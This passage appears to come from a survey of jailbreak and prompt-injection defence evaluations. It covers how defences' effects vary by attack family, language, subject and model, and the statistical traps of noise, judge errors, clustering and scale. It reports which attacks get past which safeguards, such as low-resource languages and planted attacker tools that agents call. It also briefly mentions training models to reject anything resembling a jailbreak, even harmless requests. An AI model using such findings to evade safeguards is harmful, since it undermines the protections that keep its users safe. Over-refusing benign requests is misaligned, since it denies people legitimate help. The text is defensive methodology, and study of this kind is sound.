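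How a test groups its attacks can also affect its results. Hong and colleagues report that leaving out a single method can reverse which of two attack categories appears more effective. A defence could similarly seem to fail against a whole family because of one attack in it.

There is less evidence from newer models. Luo and Han tried three combinations of defences on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, both released in 2026. All three combinations lowered the ASR for all five attacks on both models, but by widely varying amounts. On the Gemini model, the lightest combination cut the ASR from 96% to 0% for one attack but only from 92% to 57% for rewritten requests. Two of the three combinations consist entirely of guards, so one should expect them to lower the ASR for every attack. The third also includes a self-reminder, but its guards could have hidden any harm that the reminder did.

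### A defence that helped against nearly every attack

A defence can change the model's input without producing a reversal. Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026), in *AlcaTRAz*, tested a defence that inserts punctuation marks into the user's prompt before the model sees it. The idea is that many jailbreaks depend on exact wording or formatting, while ordinary questions remain understandable with a few stray symbols. An evolutionary search chose which symbols to insert and where.

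The test covered 33 open-weight models and 1,120 harmful requests, each in plain form and in 22 attack forms. A judge model scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 10 (full compliance). With the defence, the median score fell in 21 of the 23 conditions, typically by 3 points. It fell from 9 to 2 for an attack based on ciphers. The most resistant of the dangerous attacks was based on random search, and its median fell only from 10 to 8.

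This result contrasts with that of the safety prompt for agents, but the two tests differ in more than their defences. The punctuation rule was trained on 230 prompts that applied the same 22 attacks to other requests. The search therefore favoured rules that worked across all 22 attacks, and the test doesn't show whether the rule works as evenly on attacks not used in training. The attacks were also fixed in advance, so they could not adapt to the punctuation. Each median pools 33 models, which could hide a rise on some models.

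Reš and colleagues compared the rule with three other defences. The benign score in the last column measures, on the same scale, how fully the model answered 1,120 ordinary questions, so a higher score is better in that column.

| Defence | Mean harmful score | Scores of 8–10 | Scores of 0–2 | Benign score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.65 | 49.8% | 6.1% | 8.62 |
| Punctuation rule (AlcaTRAz) | 4.48 | 26.9% | 50.1% | 8.35 |
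| Random deletion of words (RA-LLM) | 5.52 | 52.7% | 40.2% | 8.28 |
| Instruction to put safety first | 5.98 | 54.8% | 31.9% | 5.70 |
| Guard model (Llama Guard) | 1.30 | 6.0% | 93.3% | 1.10 |

Random deletion and the safety-first instruction both lower the mean score but raise the share of severely harmful answers, because they move answers from the middle of the scale to both ends. Without a defence, 44% of answers score between 3 and 7, compared with 7% under random deletion. Most of the difference moves to refusals, and a little moves to the top of the scale. Random deletion therefore raises the ASR by 2.9 points if only scores of 8 or more count as successes, but lowers it by 34 points if anything above 2 counts. The pooled figures don't show whether the extra severe answers come from particular attack families.

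The guard model had by far the lowest harmful score, but it also stopped the models from answering most ordinary questions. Reš and colleagues warn that this may reflect how they set it up. A defence that blocks almost everything will help against every attack family, so a lack of reversals means little unless the model remains useful.

Even the punctuation rule sometimes backfired. Reš and colleagues mention rare cases in which a model refused the original prompt completely but gave at least some help once the punctuation was added. They don't say what these prompts had in common. The symbols may have disrupted whatever had led the model to recognise the request as harmful, but this is a guess.

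Which of two defences works better can depend on the attack, even when neither does any harm. Reš and colleagues rank defences by a combined score, which adds the fall in the harmful score to the change in the benign score. The punctuation rule came first for most models on 18 of the 22 attacks, while random deletion did slightly better on the other four. A developer who expects mainly those four attacks would have reason to choose random deletion, despite its worse average.

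## Whether a safety measure's effect changes with language, subject or model

Even within one attack family, a defence can work better in some languages, on some subjects or with some models. The arithmetic is the same as before, with languages, subjects or models as the groups, but there is less evidence. Most multilingual studies attack models that have no added defence, and very few researchers have tested models with and without a jailbreak defence in several languages.

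### Attack success by language

In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) put 385 harmful requests into 18 languages, altered them in four ways and sent them to three small models. On Llama-3.1-8B, plain translation succeeded about 8% of the time in the languages with the most training text, such as English and Chinese, and 100% of the time in Yoruba. The ranking of languages by success rate changed with the type of alteration. Writing the request in a different script succeeded 97% of the time for Chinese on Llama-3.1-8B, but never for Yoruba on the other two models.

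These differences between languages are large, and they include an interaction between language and attack. But Ifebi and colleagues tested no defence, so their results can't show whether a defence's effect depends on language. A defence could lower the rate by 5 points in both English and Yoruba, even if the two rates start far apart.

An attack's success rate without a defence limits how much the defence can change it. A defence can't raise the success rate of an attack that always succeeds, or lower the rate of one that never does. A test could therefore find that a defence helps in Yoruba and hurts in English partly because the starting rates differed.

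The rates also depend on the definition of success. Ifebi and colleagues count every answer that their judge doesn't classify as a refusal as a successful attack, even a confused but harmless reply in Yoruba. Nguyen and colleagues scored the same attacks in two ways and found that this choice can matter a great deal for low-resource languages.

The models' internal activity is one reason to expect defences to work better in some languages than in others. In the 13 languages with more training text, a simple classifier could usually tell from this activity whether a request was harmful, even when the model went on to comply. For Yoruba and Zulu, the classifier did little better than chance on activity from the models' later layers. A defence that relies on these signals might therefore work in Swahili and fail in Yoruba, but this is only a hypothesis.

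### A defence tested in ten languages

Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, ran the most direct test, trying a defence called self-verification on six models in ten languages. Self-verification is a prompt adapted from a method in which a model labels its own answer as harmful or harmless. They used plain harmful requests and two attacks, one that restates the request in formal logic and one that combines a template with a suffix optimised for GPT-4o. The requests came from HarmBench (200) and AdvBench (520).

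The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B under the template attack. Atil and colleagues published the unsafe-response rate without the defence and the percentage by which the defence changed it. The other figures can be calculated from those two.

| Language | HarmBench, off → on (%) | Simple effect | AdvBench, off → on (%) | Simple effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 47.5 → 84.5 | +37.0 | 54.0 → 80.0 | +26.0 |
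| German | 23.5 → 32.5 | +9.0 | 25.6 → 31.2 | +5.6 |
| Spanish | 23.5 → 16.5 | −7.0 | 19.8 → 15.0 | −4.8 |
| Chinese | 77.0 → 45.5 | −31.5 | 90.0 → 41.7 | −48.3 |
| Six others, averaged | 85.5 → 85.5 | 0.0 | 90.4 → 92.0 | +1.6 |
| All ten, averaged | 68.4 → 69.2 | +0.8 | 73.2 → 72.0 | −1.2 |

The defence made the attack far more successful in English and far less successful in Chinese, but a developer who saw only the last row would conclude that it did almost nothing. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the difference between languages. If the two arms are treated as separate samples, the Gail–Simon statistic for HarmBench is about 51, and with ten groups anything above 11 is significant. Attack success in each of the four languages listed by name also changed in the same direction on both collections.

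This is an extreme case, however. Across both attacks, all six models and all ten languages, self-verification raised the unsafe rate in 13 of 120 combinations on HarmBench and 9 of 120 on AdvBench. Six of the increases on each collection came from this one pairing of model and attack. Self-verification helped Llama 70B in every language under the logic attack, and it cut the template attack's success on GPT-4o in English from 15.0% to 0.5%. The reversal by language therefore depends on both the attack and the model. Under the sparsity-of-effects principle, such higher-order interactions should be very rare.

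Atil and colleagues don't explain the rise in English. They suggest that self-verification works better on models that follow instructions well, and they count Llama 70B among them, which makes the rise more puzzling. The defence may have turned some garbled answers into readable harmful ones, which would raise the unsafe rate because that rate leaves out answers the judge labelled invalid.

Qwen2.5-7B showed a second reversal on requests with no jailbreak. On both collections, self-verification raised the unsafe rate in all four high-resource languages (English, German, Spanish and Chinese) and lowered it in all three low-resource ones (Bengali, Swahili and Telugu). On HarmBench, the rate rose from 11.5% to 27.5% in English and fell from 17% to 3% in Swahili. The average over all ten languages fell by about 1 point.

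Part of this pattern comes from the starting rates. On AdvBench in English, Qwen2.5-7B gave unsafe answers to only 3 of the 520 requests without the defence, so there was almost nothing to prevent. With the defence it gave 48, an increase of 8.7 points. This is published as a relative change of −1,500%, which looks far worse than the 48% worsening for Llama 70B in English, even though Llama's rate rose by 26 points.

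### A filter built from English prompts

A filter that only blocks prompts may catch more attacks in some languages than in others, but it can't make a fixed attack more successful in any language. In *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that blocks any prompt too similar to one of 13,811 unsafe English prompts. They tried it on English prompts and on machine translations into Russian, Chinese and Arabic.

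The type of prompt mattered much more than the language. When set to block about 1% of harmless prompts, the filter caught 91.9% of unsafe English prompts in a collection of mostly standard jailbreak templates, a higher rate than for any of the translations (78.5% to 87.7%). In the most varied collection, it caught 3.3% of the unsafe English prompts, a lower rate than for any of the translations (4.5% to 6.4%).

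Alanova and colleagues also counted successful attacks on three models with and without the filter. The average reduction ranged from 96.2% in one collection to 18.6% in the most varied one. The higher figure is probably a poor guide to how well the filter would stop new attacks, because its list of unsafe prompts came from the same dataset. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the detection rates. At the strict setting, the filter caught only about a quarter of the unsafe prompts in that collection, and that quarter would have to include nearly all the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

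This study also shows how a filter's effect can appear to reverse between languages when it doesn't. Alanova and colleagues calculate the ASR with the filter on as a share of only the prompts that get past it. Suppose 30 of 100 attacks in Arabic succeed without a filter, and the filter blocks 50 attacks, including 10 of the 30. The number of successes falls from 30 to 20, but the ASR rises from 30% to 40% because the filter also removed 40 attacks that would have failed anyway. If the filter blocked fewer prompts in Russian, the Russian ASR could fall, and the filter would appear to have opposite effects in the two languages. Alanova and colleagues point out the problem and recommend looking at the number of successful attacks instead.

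### Safety instructions in groups of agents

The boldest claim about language comes from Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, who reports that the same safety instructions improved the behaviour of groups of AI agents in English and worsened it in Japanese. Nobody tries to jailbreak a model in these studies. In each run, ten agents play residents of a closed facility over 15 turns, while the people in charge make increasingly coercive demands. Fukui gave safety instructions to some, all or none of the agents and scored each run with a "collective pathology index":

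index = z(private thoughts) + z(sexual content) − z(protective speech)

Each z is the number of standard deviations between a score and an average. Sexual content and protective speech are measured as the shares of remarks that contain certain keywords, and private thoughts as the share that contain text in brackets or between asterisks. A higher index is meant to indicate a more dysfunctional group.

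In each of the first study's 150 runs, 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the agents received the instructions. Fukui compared the 0% and 100% runs using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the runs. Instructing every agent lowered the index in English (g = -1.84) but raised it in Japanese (g = 0.77).

The Japanese result is only just significant (p = 0.038), with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 1.92. Based on the published averages, the English effect is about 5.2 standard errors from zero and the Japanese effect about 2.2, so the pair passes the Gail–Simon test. But Fukui hadn't predicted the reversal, and this first study was exploratory, although the paper's abstract describes all four studies as preregistered. A later study repeated the comparison and found effects of −2.72 in English and +0.53 in Japanese. The Japanese effect has the same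 sign as before but is only about 1.4 standard errors from zero.

#### Sixteen languages and three model families

The second study extended the experiment to 16 languages and 1,174 runs. Fukui first compared groups in which every agent had the instructions with groups in which none did, and sorted the languages by whether the index rose or fell. It rose in eight languages, including Japanese, French and Dutch, and fell in the other eight, including English, Russian and Spanish. After further runs in which 30%, 50% or 70% of the agents had the instructions, Fukui reported a significant interaction between the instructions and the language group (p = 0.0003). Even if these figures are accepted, they don't establish a reversal, because the instructions lowered the index in one group and had no significant effect in the other.

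The p-value overstates the evidence for the interaction. The reported slopes match a fit to all five conditions, including the runs that Fukui used to sort the languages. Sorting 16 noisy differences by sign will produce one group with rises and another with falls, even if the languages don't really differ. In the new runs alone, going from 30% to 70% of agents raised the index by an average of 0.11 in the first group and lowered it by 0.10 in the second. The gap of 0.21 has a standard error of about 0.22, so the new runs don't confirm the interaction, although they cover a narrower range. Some of the published changes are also wrong or on a different scale. For example, the paper lists a rise of 1.87 for Dutch, but the averages in the same table differ by 0.19.

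The fourth study tried two more model families, with ten runs per condition.

| Model | English, g | Japanese, g |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B (first study) | −1.84 | +0.77 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.21 | −0.50 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | −0.62 | −0.14 |

The index fell in English for all three models, though not significantly for Qwen. In Japanese it rose only for Llama. This is weak evidence that the effect depends on the model, because neither of the other two Japanese results is distinguishable from zero and the gap between Llama and Qwen is only about 1.6 standard errors. The instructions also failed Fukui's own check on the two new models, because they didn't make the agents use enough additional protective language.

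#### What the index measures

The index is the weakest part of the case. Of its three components, only private thoughts differed significantly between the two groups of languages in the second study. The safety instructions tell each agent to run through a list of internal checks before every reply, so an agent that writes more of its reasoning in brackets may just be following those instructions.

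A different measure could also give a different answer. When the people in charge demanded silence near the end of the first study, Japanese-speaking agents refused 52% of the time without the instructions and 74% with them. A tester who counted these refusals would conclude that the instructions helped in Japanese. Fukui argues that the refusals were vague appeals to the group. About 89% of protective speech in Japanese appealed to group harmony, compared with 41% in English, where agents more often defended a particular person or proposed a change to the rules.

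Fukui also gave the safety instructions in English in every run, so the Japanese result could come from mixing two languages rather than from how safety instructions work in Japanese. Fukui acknowledges this possibility. A run with the instructions translated into Japanese could test it.

### Differences by subject

Defences may also work better on some subjects than others, but there is little direct evidence that their effect reverses on any subject. In the PandaGuard tests, the attack success rate (ASR) fell in every category of harm when defences were on.

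The MLCommons benchmark has detailed results by subject, but it varies the attack rather than a defence. The first column of figures gives the average change across eight models when Maple and colleagues applied jailbreak attacks to plain requests.

| Subject | Change, in points | Unsafe, plain request | Unsafe, jailbreak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Violent crimes | +15.11 | 1.56% | 16.67% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | +14.20 | 3.65% | 17.85% |
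| Non-violent crimes | +11.59 | 8.85% | 20.45% |
| Sex-related crimes | +9.58 | 7.29% | 16.87% |
| Child sexual exploitation | +9.57 | 5.21% | 14.78% |
| Intellectual property | +8.60 | 14.06% | 22.66% |
| Defamation | +8.29 | 11.46% | 19.74% |
| Hate | +4.08 | 17.71% | 21.79% |
| Privacy | +2.89 | 17.71% | 20.60% |
| Suicide and self-harm | +1.99 | 14.06% | 16.05% |
| Sexual content | −2.64 | 20.31% | 17.67% |

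The attacks narrowed the range of unsafe rates across subjects from almost 19 points for plain requests to 8. Maple and colleagues attribute this to how reliably models refuse plain requests about violent crime or weapons, which leaves an attack more refusals to overturn. Unsafe rates that start high also have less room to rise.

The fall for sexual content may be noise. The figure for plain requests comes from only 192 responses (24 requests to each of eight models), 39 of them unsafe. Even if the responses were independent, the figure's standard error would be about 2.9 percentage points, which is larger than the fall.

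How Maple and colleagues chose the requests also affects these figures. They tried about 12,000 prompts on 12 models, dropped those that fewer than two models answered unsafely, and favoured those that most models handled safely among the rest. Two reviewers then picked 24 prompts per subject that were clear and easy to transform. This selection left room for attacks to make safe responses unsafe, but the results don't show how attacks would change the rates for typical requests about each subject.

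### Differences by model

The effect of the attacks varied more between models than between subjects. Attacks raised the unsafe rate by an average of about 21 points in the three smaller models. The average rise across all models was 7.57 points, which implies an average change of about zero in the five larger ones. The rate fell in three of those five (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) and rose by 3.3 points in GPT-OSS 120B.

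Maple and colleagues offer several explanations for the falls, and their results can't separate them:

- The model may have failed to decode or follow the transformed request.
- The judge may have failed to recognise harm in an oddly formatted answer.
- The model may have recognised the jailbreak and refused because of its form.

If the third explanation is right, a developer could make a model score better under attack than on plain requests by training it to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, even harmless requests. Maple and colleagues therefore recommend reading these scores alongside a model's general capabilities.

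The difference between smaller and larger systems is also less certain than it looks. The dividing line is 31 billion parameters, and Gemma 4 31B, which counts as large, is on it. Moving that model to the smaller group would cut the smaller systems' average rise from about 21 points to less than 16. One of the three smaller systems, Qwen 2.5 7B, was at a disadvantage because Maple and colleagues had used it to generate one of the attacks and to choose the most effective settings for the attacks in general.

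None of this shows whether an added defence would help some of these models and hurt others, as the safety prompt for tool-using agents appeared to do. Readers also can't check whether the three models that improved under attack account for the fall in unsafe sexual content, because MLCommons is withholding each model's results by subject until it can publish them with margins of error.

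## Whether measured reversals survive noise, judge errors and a change of scale

Most of the reported rises in attack success are small. For example, the safety prompt for tool-using agents let through about two more function-overlapping attacks per model, out of 23. A rise of that size can come from chance variation between test runs, a few unusual requests, or a judge that misreads the defended model's answers. Some differences between effects also disappear when the tester measures them in odds instead of percentage points. Few studies check for any of this. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (Machado, Macedo and colleagues, 2025) found that only 10% of 40 papers on safety evaluation used statistical methods to analyse the attack success rate in more depth.

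### Verdicts that depend on the order of a list

In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) studied a benchmark of 400 test cases for AI agents. In each case the agent has a task from the user, two legitimate tools and one tool planted by an attacker. The attack succeeds if the agent calls the planted tool. The order in which the agent sees the tools depends on the "hash seed", a number that the programming language Python picks at random each time it starts and that is unrelated to the agent, the attack or the defence.

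Each of the seven agents reproduced its 400 verdicts exactly when the seed stayed the same. With a new seed, up to 17% of the verdicts changed for Llama-3.1-8B, the most sensitive agent. Its ASR moved by at most 5 points because changes in the two directions largely cancelled out. For Gemma-3-27B, 7% of the verdicts changed between two seeds while the ASR stayed at 8.2%.

Breaking results down by attack family leaves fewer cases over which such changes can cancel out. If two runs disagree on a share I of N cases, and the cases vary independently, the ASR has a standard deviation of √(I / 2N). For Llama-3.1-8B, I is about 13.6%, which gives 1.3 points over 400 cases. Over a family of 40 cases it would be 4.1 points, and the difference between two arms with unrelated tool orders would have a standard deviation of 5.8 points. A defence with no effect would then seem to raise the ASR of any given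 family by 6 points or more about 15% of the time. With ten such families, the chance of at least one rise that large is about 80%.

Bounite and Iklassov reduced this noise by shuffling the tools with a random key and using the same key with the defence on and off, so that each case kept the same tool order. They tried this on the sandwich defence, which repeats the user's task after every tool result. At two single seeds, the defence had lowered the ASR of Llama-3.1-8B by 4.5 and 1.8 points. Over eight matched keys, the average reduction was 4.6 points. They then fixed the analysis in advance and drew eight new keys. The ASR fell under every one, by 4.8 points on average. If the defence did nothing, the chance that all eight differences would have the same sign is 2/2⁸, or 0.8%, which becomes 1.6% after a correction for testing two agents.

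Repeated runs can't reveal a bias that is the same in every run. The benchmark's attacker tools all have names that start with a capital letter, which Python sorts before lowercase letters. Sorting the tools by name put the attacker's tool at the top of the list, and 48.2% of attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded. With the list reversed, 29.5% succeeded. A tester who used a different order in each arm of a comparison could mistake this 18.7-point gap for the effect of a defence.

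One reversal survived a worst-case allowance for noise. Delimiters, a defence that puts markers around the user's task, lowered one agent's ASR and raised another's. Bounite and Iklassov compared each effect with a margin, which they calculated by adding the shares of verdicts that changed with a new seed in the two arms. They assumed that all of those changes could work against the effect.

| Agent | Change in ASR at two seeds, in points | Margin | Cases with a tool call, off → on | ASR in those cases, off → on |
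| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −8.2, −8.5 | 5.2 | 80.8% → 44.2% | 24.5% → 26.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | +18.0, +20.5 | 8.0 | 50.2% → 82.5% | 19.4% → 33.6% |

Both effects exceed their margins. If the arms are treated as separate samples of 400 cases, the fall at the first seed is about 3.2 standard errors and the rise about 6.7, so the pair easily passes the Gail–Simon test. This is firmer evidence of a reversal than the safety-prompt experiment provided, but the reversal is between two models under one kind of attack, so it doesn't show that a defence's effect changes sign between attack families. Five of the eighteen combinations of agent and defence had effects that exceeded their margins, and the rise was the only increase among them.

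The last two columns show that Qwen3.5-9B stopped using tools in many cases when delimiters were added. The benchmark counts an agent that does nothing as having resisted the attack, which helps explain the drop on that model. When the agent did use a tool, it was no more resistant than without delimiters. Qwen3-8B used tools more often with delimiters and fell for a larger share of attacks when it did.

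### Many prompts about few requests

The 400 cases in that benchmark come from only ten scenarios. Cases that share a scenario or a harmful request tend to succeed or fail together, which statisticians call clustering. A tester who ignores clustering will overestimate how strong the evidence is.

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) attacked Vicuna-7B with no safeguard and then through each of seven safeguards, using 100 harmful requests and three independent runs. They generated the attacks with a genetic search, which recombined stock sentences and kept the combinations that worked best. In a statistical model of the log-odds of success, the choice of request accounted for 69% of the variance that remained after allowing for the safeguard. The figure was 39% for a second family of attacks, in which a language model rewrites the request.

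For a count of successes and failures, the relevant figure is the correlation between attempts on the same request. Between repeat runs of the genetic search on the undefended model it was 0.62. The standard formula for the effective sample size is:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (c − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of attempts, c is the number of attempts on each request, and ρ is the correlation. Three runs on 100 requests make 300 attempts, equivalent to only 300 / 2.24, or about 134, independent ones. For the undefended ASR of 74%, Alotaibi and Ahmed give a 95% interval of about ±5 points, which treats all 300 attempts as independent. Allowing for the clustering widens it to about ±7.4 points. Each additional run on the same 100 requests helps less, because even an unlimited number would be equivalent to no more than 100 / 0.62, or about 161, independent attempts.

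The loss is greater when a tester builds an attack family by putting a few requests into many templates. If ten requests in ten templates were correlated this strongly, the 100 prompts would be worth about 15. (This matters for conclusions about harmful requests in general. A tester who cares only about those ten can treat them as fixed.)

Using the same requests in both arms recovers much of the lost precision. Pairing multiplies the variance of the difference between the arms by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the arms' results on the same request. With ρ = 0.62, 100 paired requests are about as informative as 263 separate requests in each arm.

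The perturbation aggregator, a safeguard that sends the model several scrambled copies of the prompt and returns an answer from the majority, lowered the attack success rate on Vicuna from 74% to 65%. The difference is about 2.5 standard errors when the arms are treated as separate samples. Matching attempts by request and run raises it to about 3.8, with 43 attempts succeeding only without the aggregator and 15 only with it. Both standard-error figures are somewhat too high because they are calculated as if the three runs on each request were independent.

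Pairing removes differences in how hard the requests are, but the defence's effect still varies from request to request. If a defence backfires on three of the ten requests in a family, testing more templates will give a more precise estimate of its effect on those three but won't show how common such requests are.

### Attackers that searched harder

The same study contains a false rise large enough to look like a convincing reversal. On Llama-2-7B-chat, which refuses more readily than Vicuna, the genetic search succeeded on 15% of attempts against the undefended model and 50% against the model with the aggregator. But Alotaibi and Ahmed had started each search against a safeguard from the prompts that the undefended search had found, and then let it continue. The attacker had therefore done more searching in the defended arm. They also ran identical prompts with and without the aggregator:

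| Source of the prompts | ASR, aggregator off | ASR, aggregator on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search against the undefended model | 15% | 17% |
| Search against the aggregator | 42% | 53% |

The 35-point rise shrinks to 2 points on one set of prompts and 11 on the other, and the 11-point rise isn't significant (p = 0.09). On Vicuna, the aggregator lowered the ASR on both sets of prompts. A reversal between the two models is therefore still possible, but most of the apparent harm came from stronger prompts.

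Three other safeguards also seemed to raise the ASR on Llama-2, although they only block prompts and so can't make a fixed prompt more successful. For one of them, a classifier that reads the model's internal activity, the ASR went from 15% to 30%. Unequal searching can evidently produce a false rise of about 15 points.

Unequal effort can also look like a difference between attack families. The genetic search tried a median of 720 candidate prompts per request, while the rewriting attack tried 24. Against undefended Vicuna they succeeded 74% and 22% of the time, and the gap may reflect the number of attempts more than the attacks themselves. Unequal effort can't explain the result with a guard model, where the genetic search succeeded 3% of the time and the rewriting attack 19%, despite trying a thirtieth as many prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed think the guard classifies the stock sentences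 as a jailbreak but many of the rewritten requests as harmless.

### When the judge is wrong

A judge can make two kinds of mistake. Let f be the false-alarm rate, the share of failed attacks that the judge counts as successes, and let m be the miss rate, the share of successful attacks that it counts as failures. If the true ASR is t, the judge correctly counts a share (1 − m)t of all attempts and wrongly counts a further f(1 − t). So:

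measured ASR = f + (1 − f − m) × true ASR

Nguyen and colleagues give the same relation in different notation. If f and m are the same with the defence on and off, the first term cancels when the tester subtracts one arm from the other:

measured effect = (1 − f − m) × true effect

The judge's errors then shrink the effect but don't change its sign, as long as f and m add up to less than 1. Any judge that does better than guessing meets that condition.

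Judge errors can shrink a measured effect by more than half. Maple and colleagues checked the MLCommons judge against human labels and found a false-alarm rate of 37.9% and a miss rate of 16.4%. Those rates multiply any true difference by 1 − 0.379 − 0.164, or 0.457, so a true reduction of 20 points would appear as about 9. Detecting the smaller effect would take nearly five times as many prompts as detecting the full 20 points.

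However, those error rates can't apply to the whole benchmark. A false-alarm rate of 37.9% would make the measured ASR at least 37.9% even if every response were safe, but the benchmark's unsafe rate under attack was 18.65%. The judge's false-alarm rate must therefore have been much lower on the benchmark than on the labelled sample, possibly because the benchmark had a larger share of plain refusals, which are easy to judge. The rate evidently depends on the kind of answer the model writes, so a defence that changes the model's answers can also change the judge's false-alarm rate.

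Suppose a safety prompt lowers the true ASR from 30% to 20%, and the judge misses 10% of successful attacks in both arms. Without the prompt, the judge wrongly flags 5% of safe answers. With the prompt, the model writes long, cautious answers that discuss the dangerous subject, and the judge wrongly flags 25% of them.

measured ASR, defence off = 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.30 = 30.5%

measured ASR, defence on = 0.25 + 0.65 × 0.20 = 38.0%

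A true improvement of 10 points is measured as a harm of 7.5 points. In this example, a rise of only about 11 points in the false-alarm rate would hide the improvement completely. When the ASR is lower, a smaller rise is enough, because false alarms come from safe answers and there are more of those. If the true ASR fell from 5% to 2%, a rise of less than 3 points would hide the improvement.

Judge errors that differ between attack families, but not between arms, are less dangerous because they shrink each family's effect by a different factor without changing its sign. If a defence cuts the success rates of role-play and encoding attacks by 20 points each, and the factors are 0.9 and 0.457, the tester will measure reductions of 18 and about 9 points and may report an interaction that doesn't exist. A judge can create a false reversal only if its errors change when the defence is switched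 on.

Judge errors can differ greatly between attack families. Nguyen and colleagues scored 150 low-resource-language attempts with two judges. Keyword matching counted 144 as successes, which ranked the family first of eight, while a model judge counted 4, which ranked it last. Keyword matching counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and many of the answers were neither refusals nor harmful. Of 50 final answers from Vicuna that Nguyen and colleagues reviewed, 31 only translated the request back into English. If the model judge was right, keyword matching wrongly counted at least 140 of the 146 failures (96%) as successes. It would therefore shrink the measured effect of any defence against this family to about 4% of its true size or less.

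No judge was consistently the strictest. A third judge, a trained classifier, counted no successes for an attack built on nested fiction, while the model judge counted 37%. Nguyen and colleagues tested no defence and had no independent human labels for these responses, so their results show that the judges disagreed, but not which was right.

Scoring errors can also change with the defence. The judge used by Alotaibi and Ahmed declined to grade the answers to 28 of 300 attempts on undefended Vicuna, but none with the guard model on, because the guard had blocked nearly everything harmful. Counting those 28 as failed attacks would have lowered the undefended ASR from 74% to 66% and left the guarded ASR at 3%, making the guard look 8 points less effective than it was. Alotaibi and Ahmed used a second judge to settle these cases.

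Bounite and Iklassov found that a scoring error had hidden a possible harm of using delimiters. With delimiters on, the software that formats messages for one agent, Mistral-Nemo-12B, rejected at least 64 of the 400 requests, compared with 4 without the defence. The benchmark scored every rejected request as a failed attack, so the ASR was 30.0% with delimiters and 30.5% without. On the 320 cases that reached the model in every run, the ASR rose from 30.3% without delimiters to 35.6% with them.

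Repeated tries make false alarms more common. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of failed tries as successes, and a request counts as a success when any of its 50 tries does, about 39.5% of requests will count as successes even if every try failed. An arm that is allowed more tries can therefore look less safe than the other, even if the judge's error rate is the same in both.

### Percentage points and odds

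Even with no noise and a perfect judge, some interactions depend on how the tester measures change. Suppose a defence halves the attacker's odds of success in each of three attack families.

| ASR, defence off | Odds, off → on | ASR, defence on | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 9 → 4.5 | 82% | −8 | −0.69 |
| 50% | 1 → 0.5 | 33% | −17 | −0.69 |
| 5% | 0.053 → 0.026 | 2.6% | −2.4 | −0.69 |

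The interaction is large in percentage points but absent in log-odds. The same proportional change in the odds produces all three rows, so the differences in points don't show that the defence acts differently on the three families.

Psychologists who study memory have the same problem. They measure the share of words that people recall, but want to draw conclusions about how much information is stored, and often know only that more information means more recall. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, took one set of results in which forgetting looked faster in one condition than in another, and interpreted it using four possible curves relating memory to recall. Forgetting was faster in that condition under two of the curves, equally fast in both conditions under the third, and slower under the fourth.

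Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, call an interaction removable if some order-preserving change of scale gets rid of it. In their driving example, speeding up by 10 km/h on a 100 km trip saves 30 minutes if the driver was going 40 km/h, but only about 14 minutes if the driver was going 60. They also reviewed textbooks and published articles, surveyed students and staff, and concluded that experimental psychologists were still generally unaware of the problem 33 years after Loftus's paper.

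No strictly increasing change of scale can remove a sign reversal. Let g be any strictly increasing function of the ASR, such as the log-odds. If the defence lowers the ASR for role-play and raises it for encoding, it also lowers g for role-play and raises g for encoding. The two effects therefore have opposite signs for every choice of g and cannot be equal.

An interaction also survives every such change of scale if the defence changes which attack is stronger, even when it helps against both. For example, the guard model on Vicuna cut the success rate of the genetic search from 74% to 3% and that of the rewriting attack from 22% to 19%. If the two effects were equal on some scale, the gap between the attacks on that scale would be the same with and without the guard. But the gap changes sign, because the genetic search succeeds more often than the rewriting attack without the guard and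 less often with it. If an interaction between two families and one defence has neither kind of crossing, then, barring ties, some such change of scale removes it.

With at least three defences and three families, an interaction can be impossible to remove even without a crossing. Loftus gives a set of figures that works equally well as a table of success rates:

| | Family 1 | Family 2 | Family 3 |
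| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defence A | 10% | 35% | 55% |
| Defence B | 45% | 50% | 65% |
| Defence C | 50% | 70% | 90% |

The defences have the same order in every column and the families have the same order in every row. If some scale removed the interaction, each cell on that scale would be the sum of a score for its defence and a score for its family. Since 70% is more than 65%, C + 2 (the score for C plus the score for 2) must exceed B + 3. Since 45% is more than 35%, B + 1 must exceed A + 2. Adding these inequalities and cancelling the shared terms gives C + 1 > A + 3. But the table has 50% for C with 1 and 55% for A with 3, so no scale removes the interaction.

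The average effect is less robust to a change of scale than a reversal is. Suppose a defence lowers the success rate of one attack family from 50% to 40% and raises that of another from 2% to 5%. With equal weights, the average change is −3.5 percentage points, so the defence appears to help. In log-odds, the changes are −0.41 and +0.95, which average +0.27, so it appears to harm. Anyone who reports only an average therefore has to defend the choice of both scale and weights, while the statement that the defence lowered one family's success rate and raised the other's is true on both scales.

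This protection applies to true success rates. Loftus warns that measured averages can cross when the true ones don't, so the tester still has to rule out noise. For interactions that a change of scale might remove, *A shape-constrained regression and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing* (2026) recommends reporting the results on two or more scales when the right one is uncertain.

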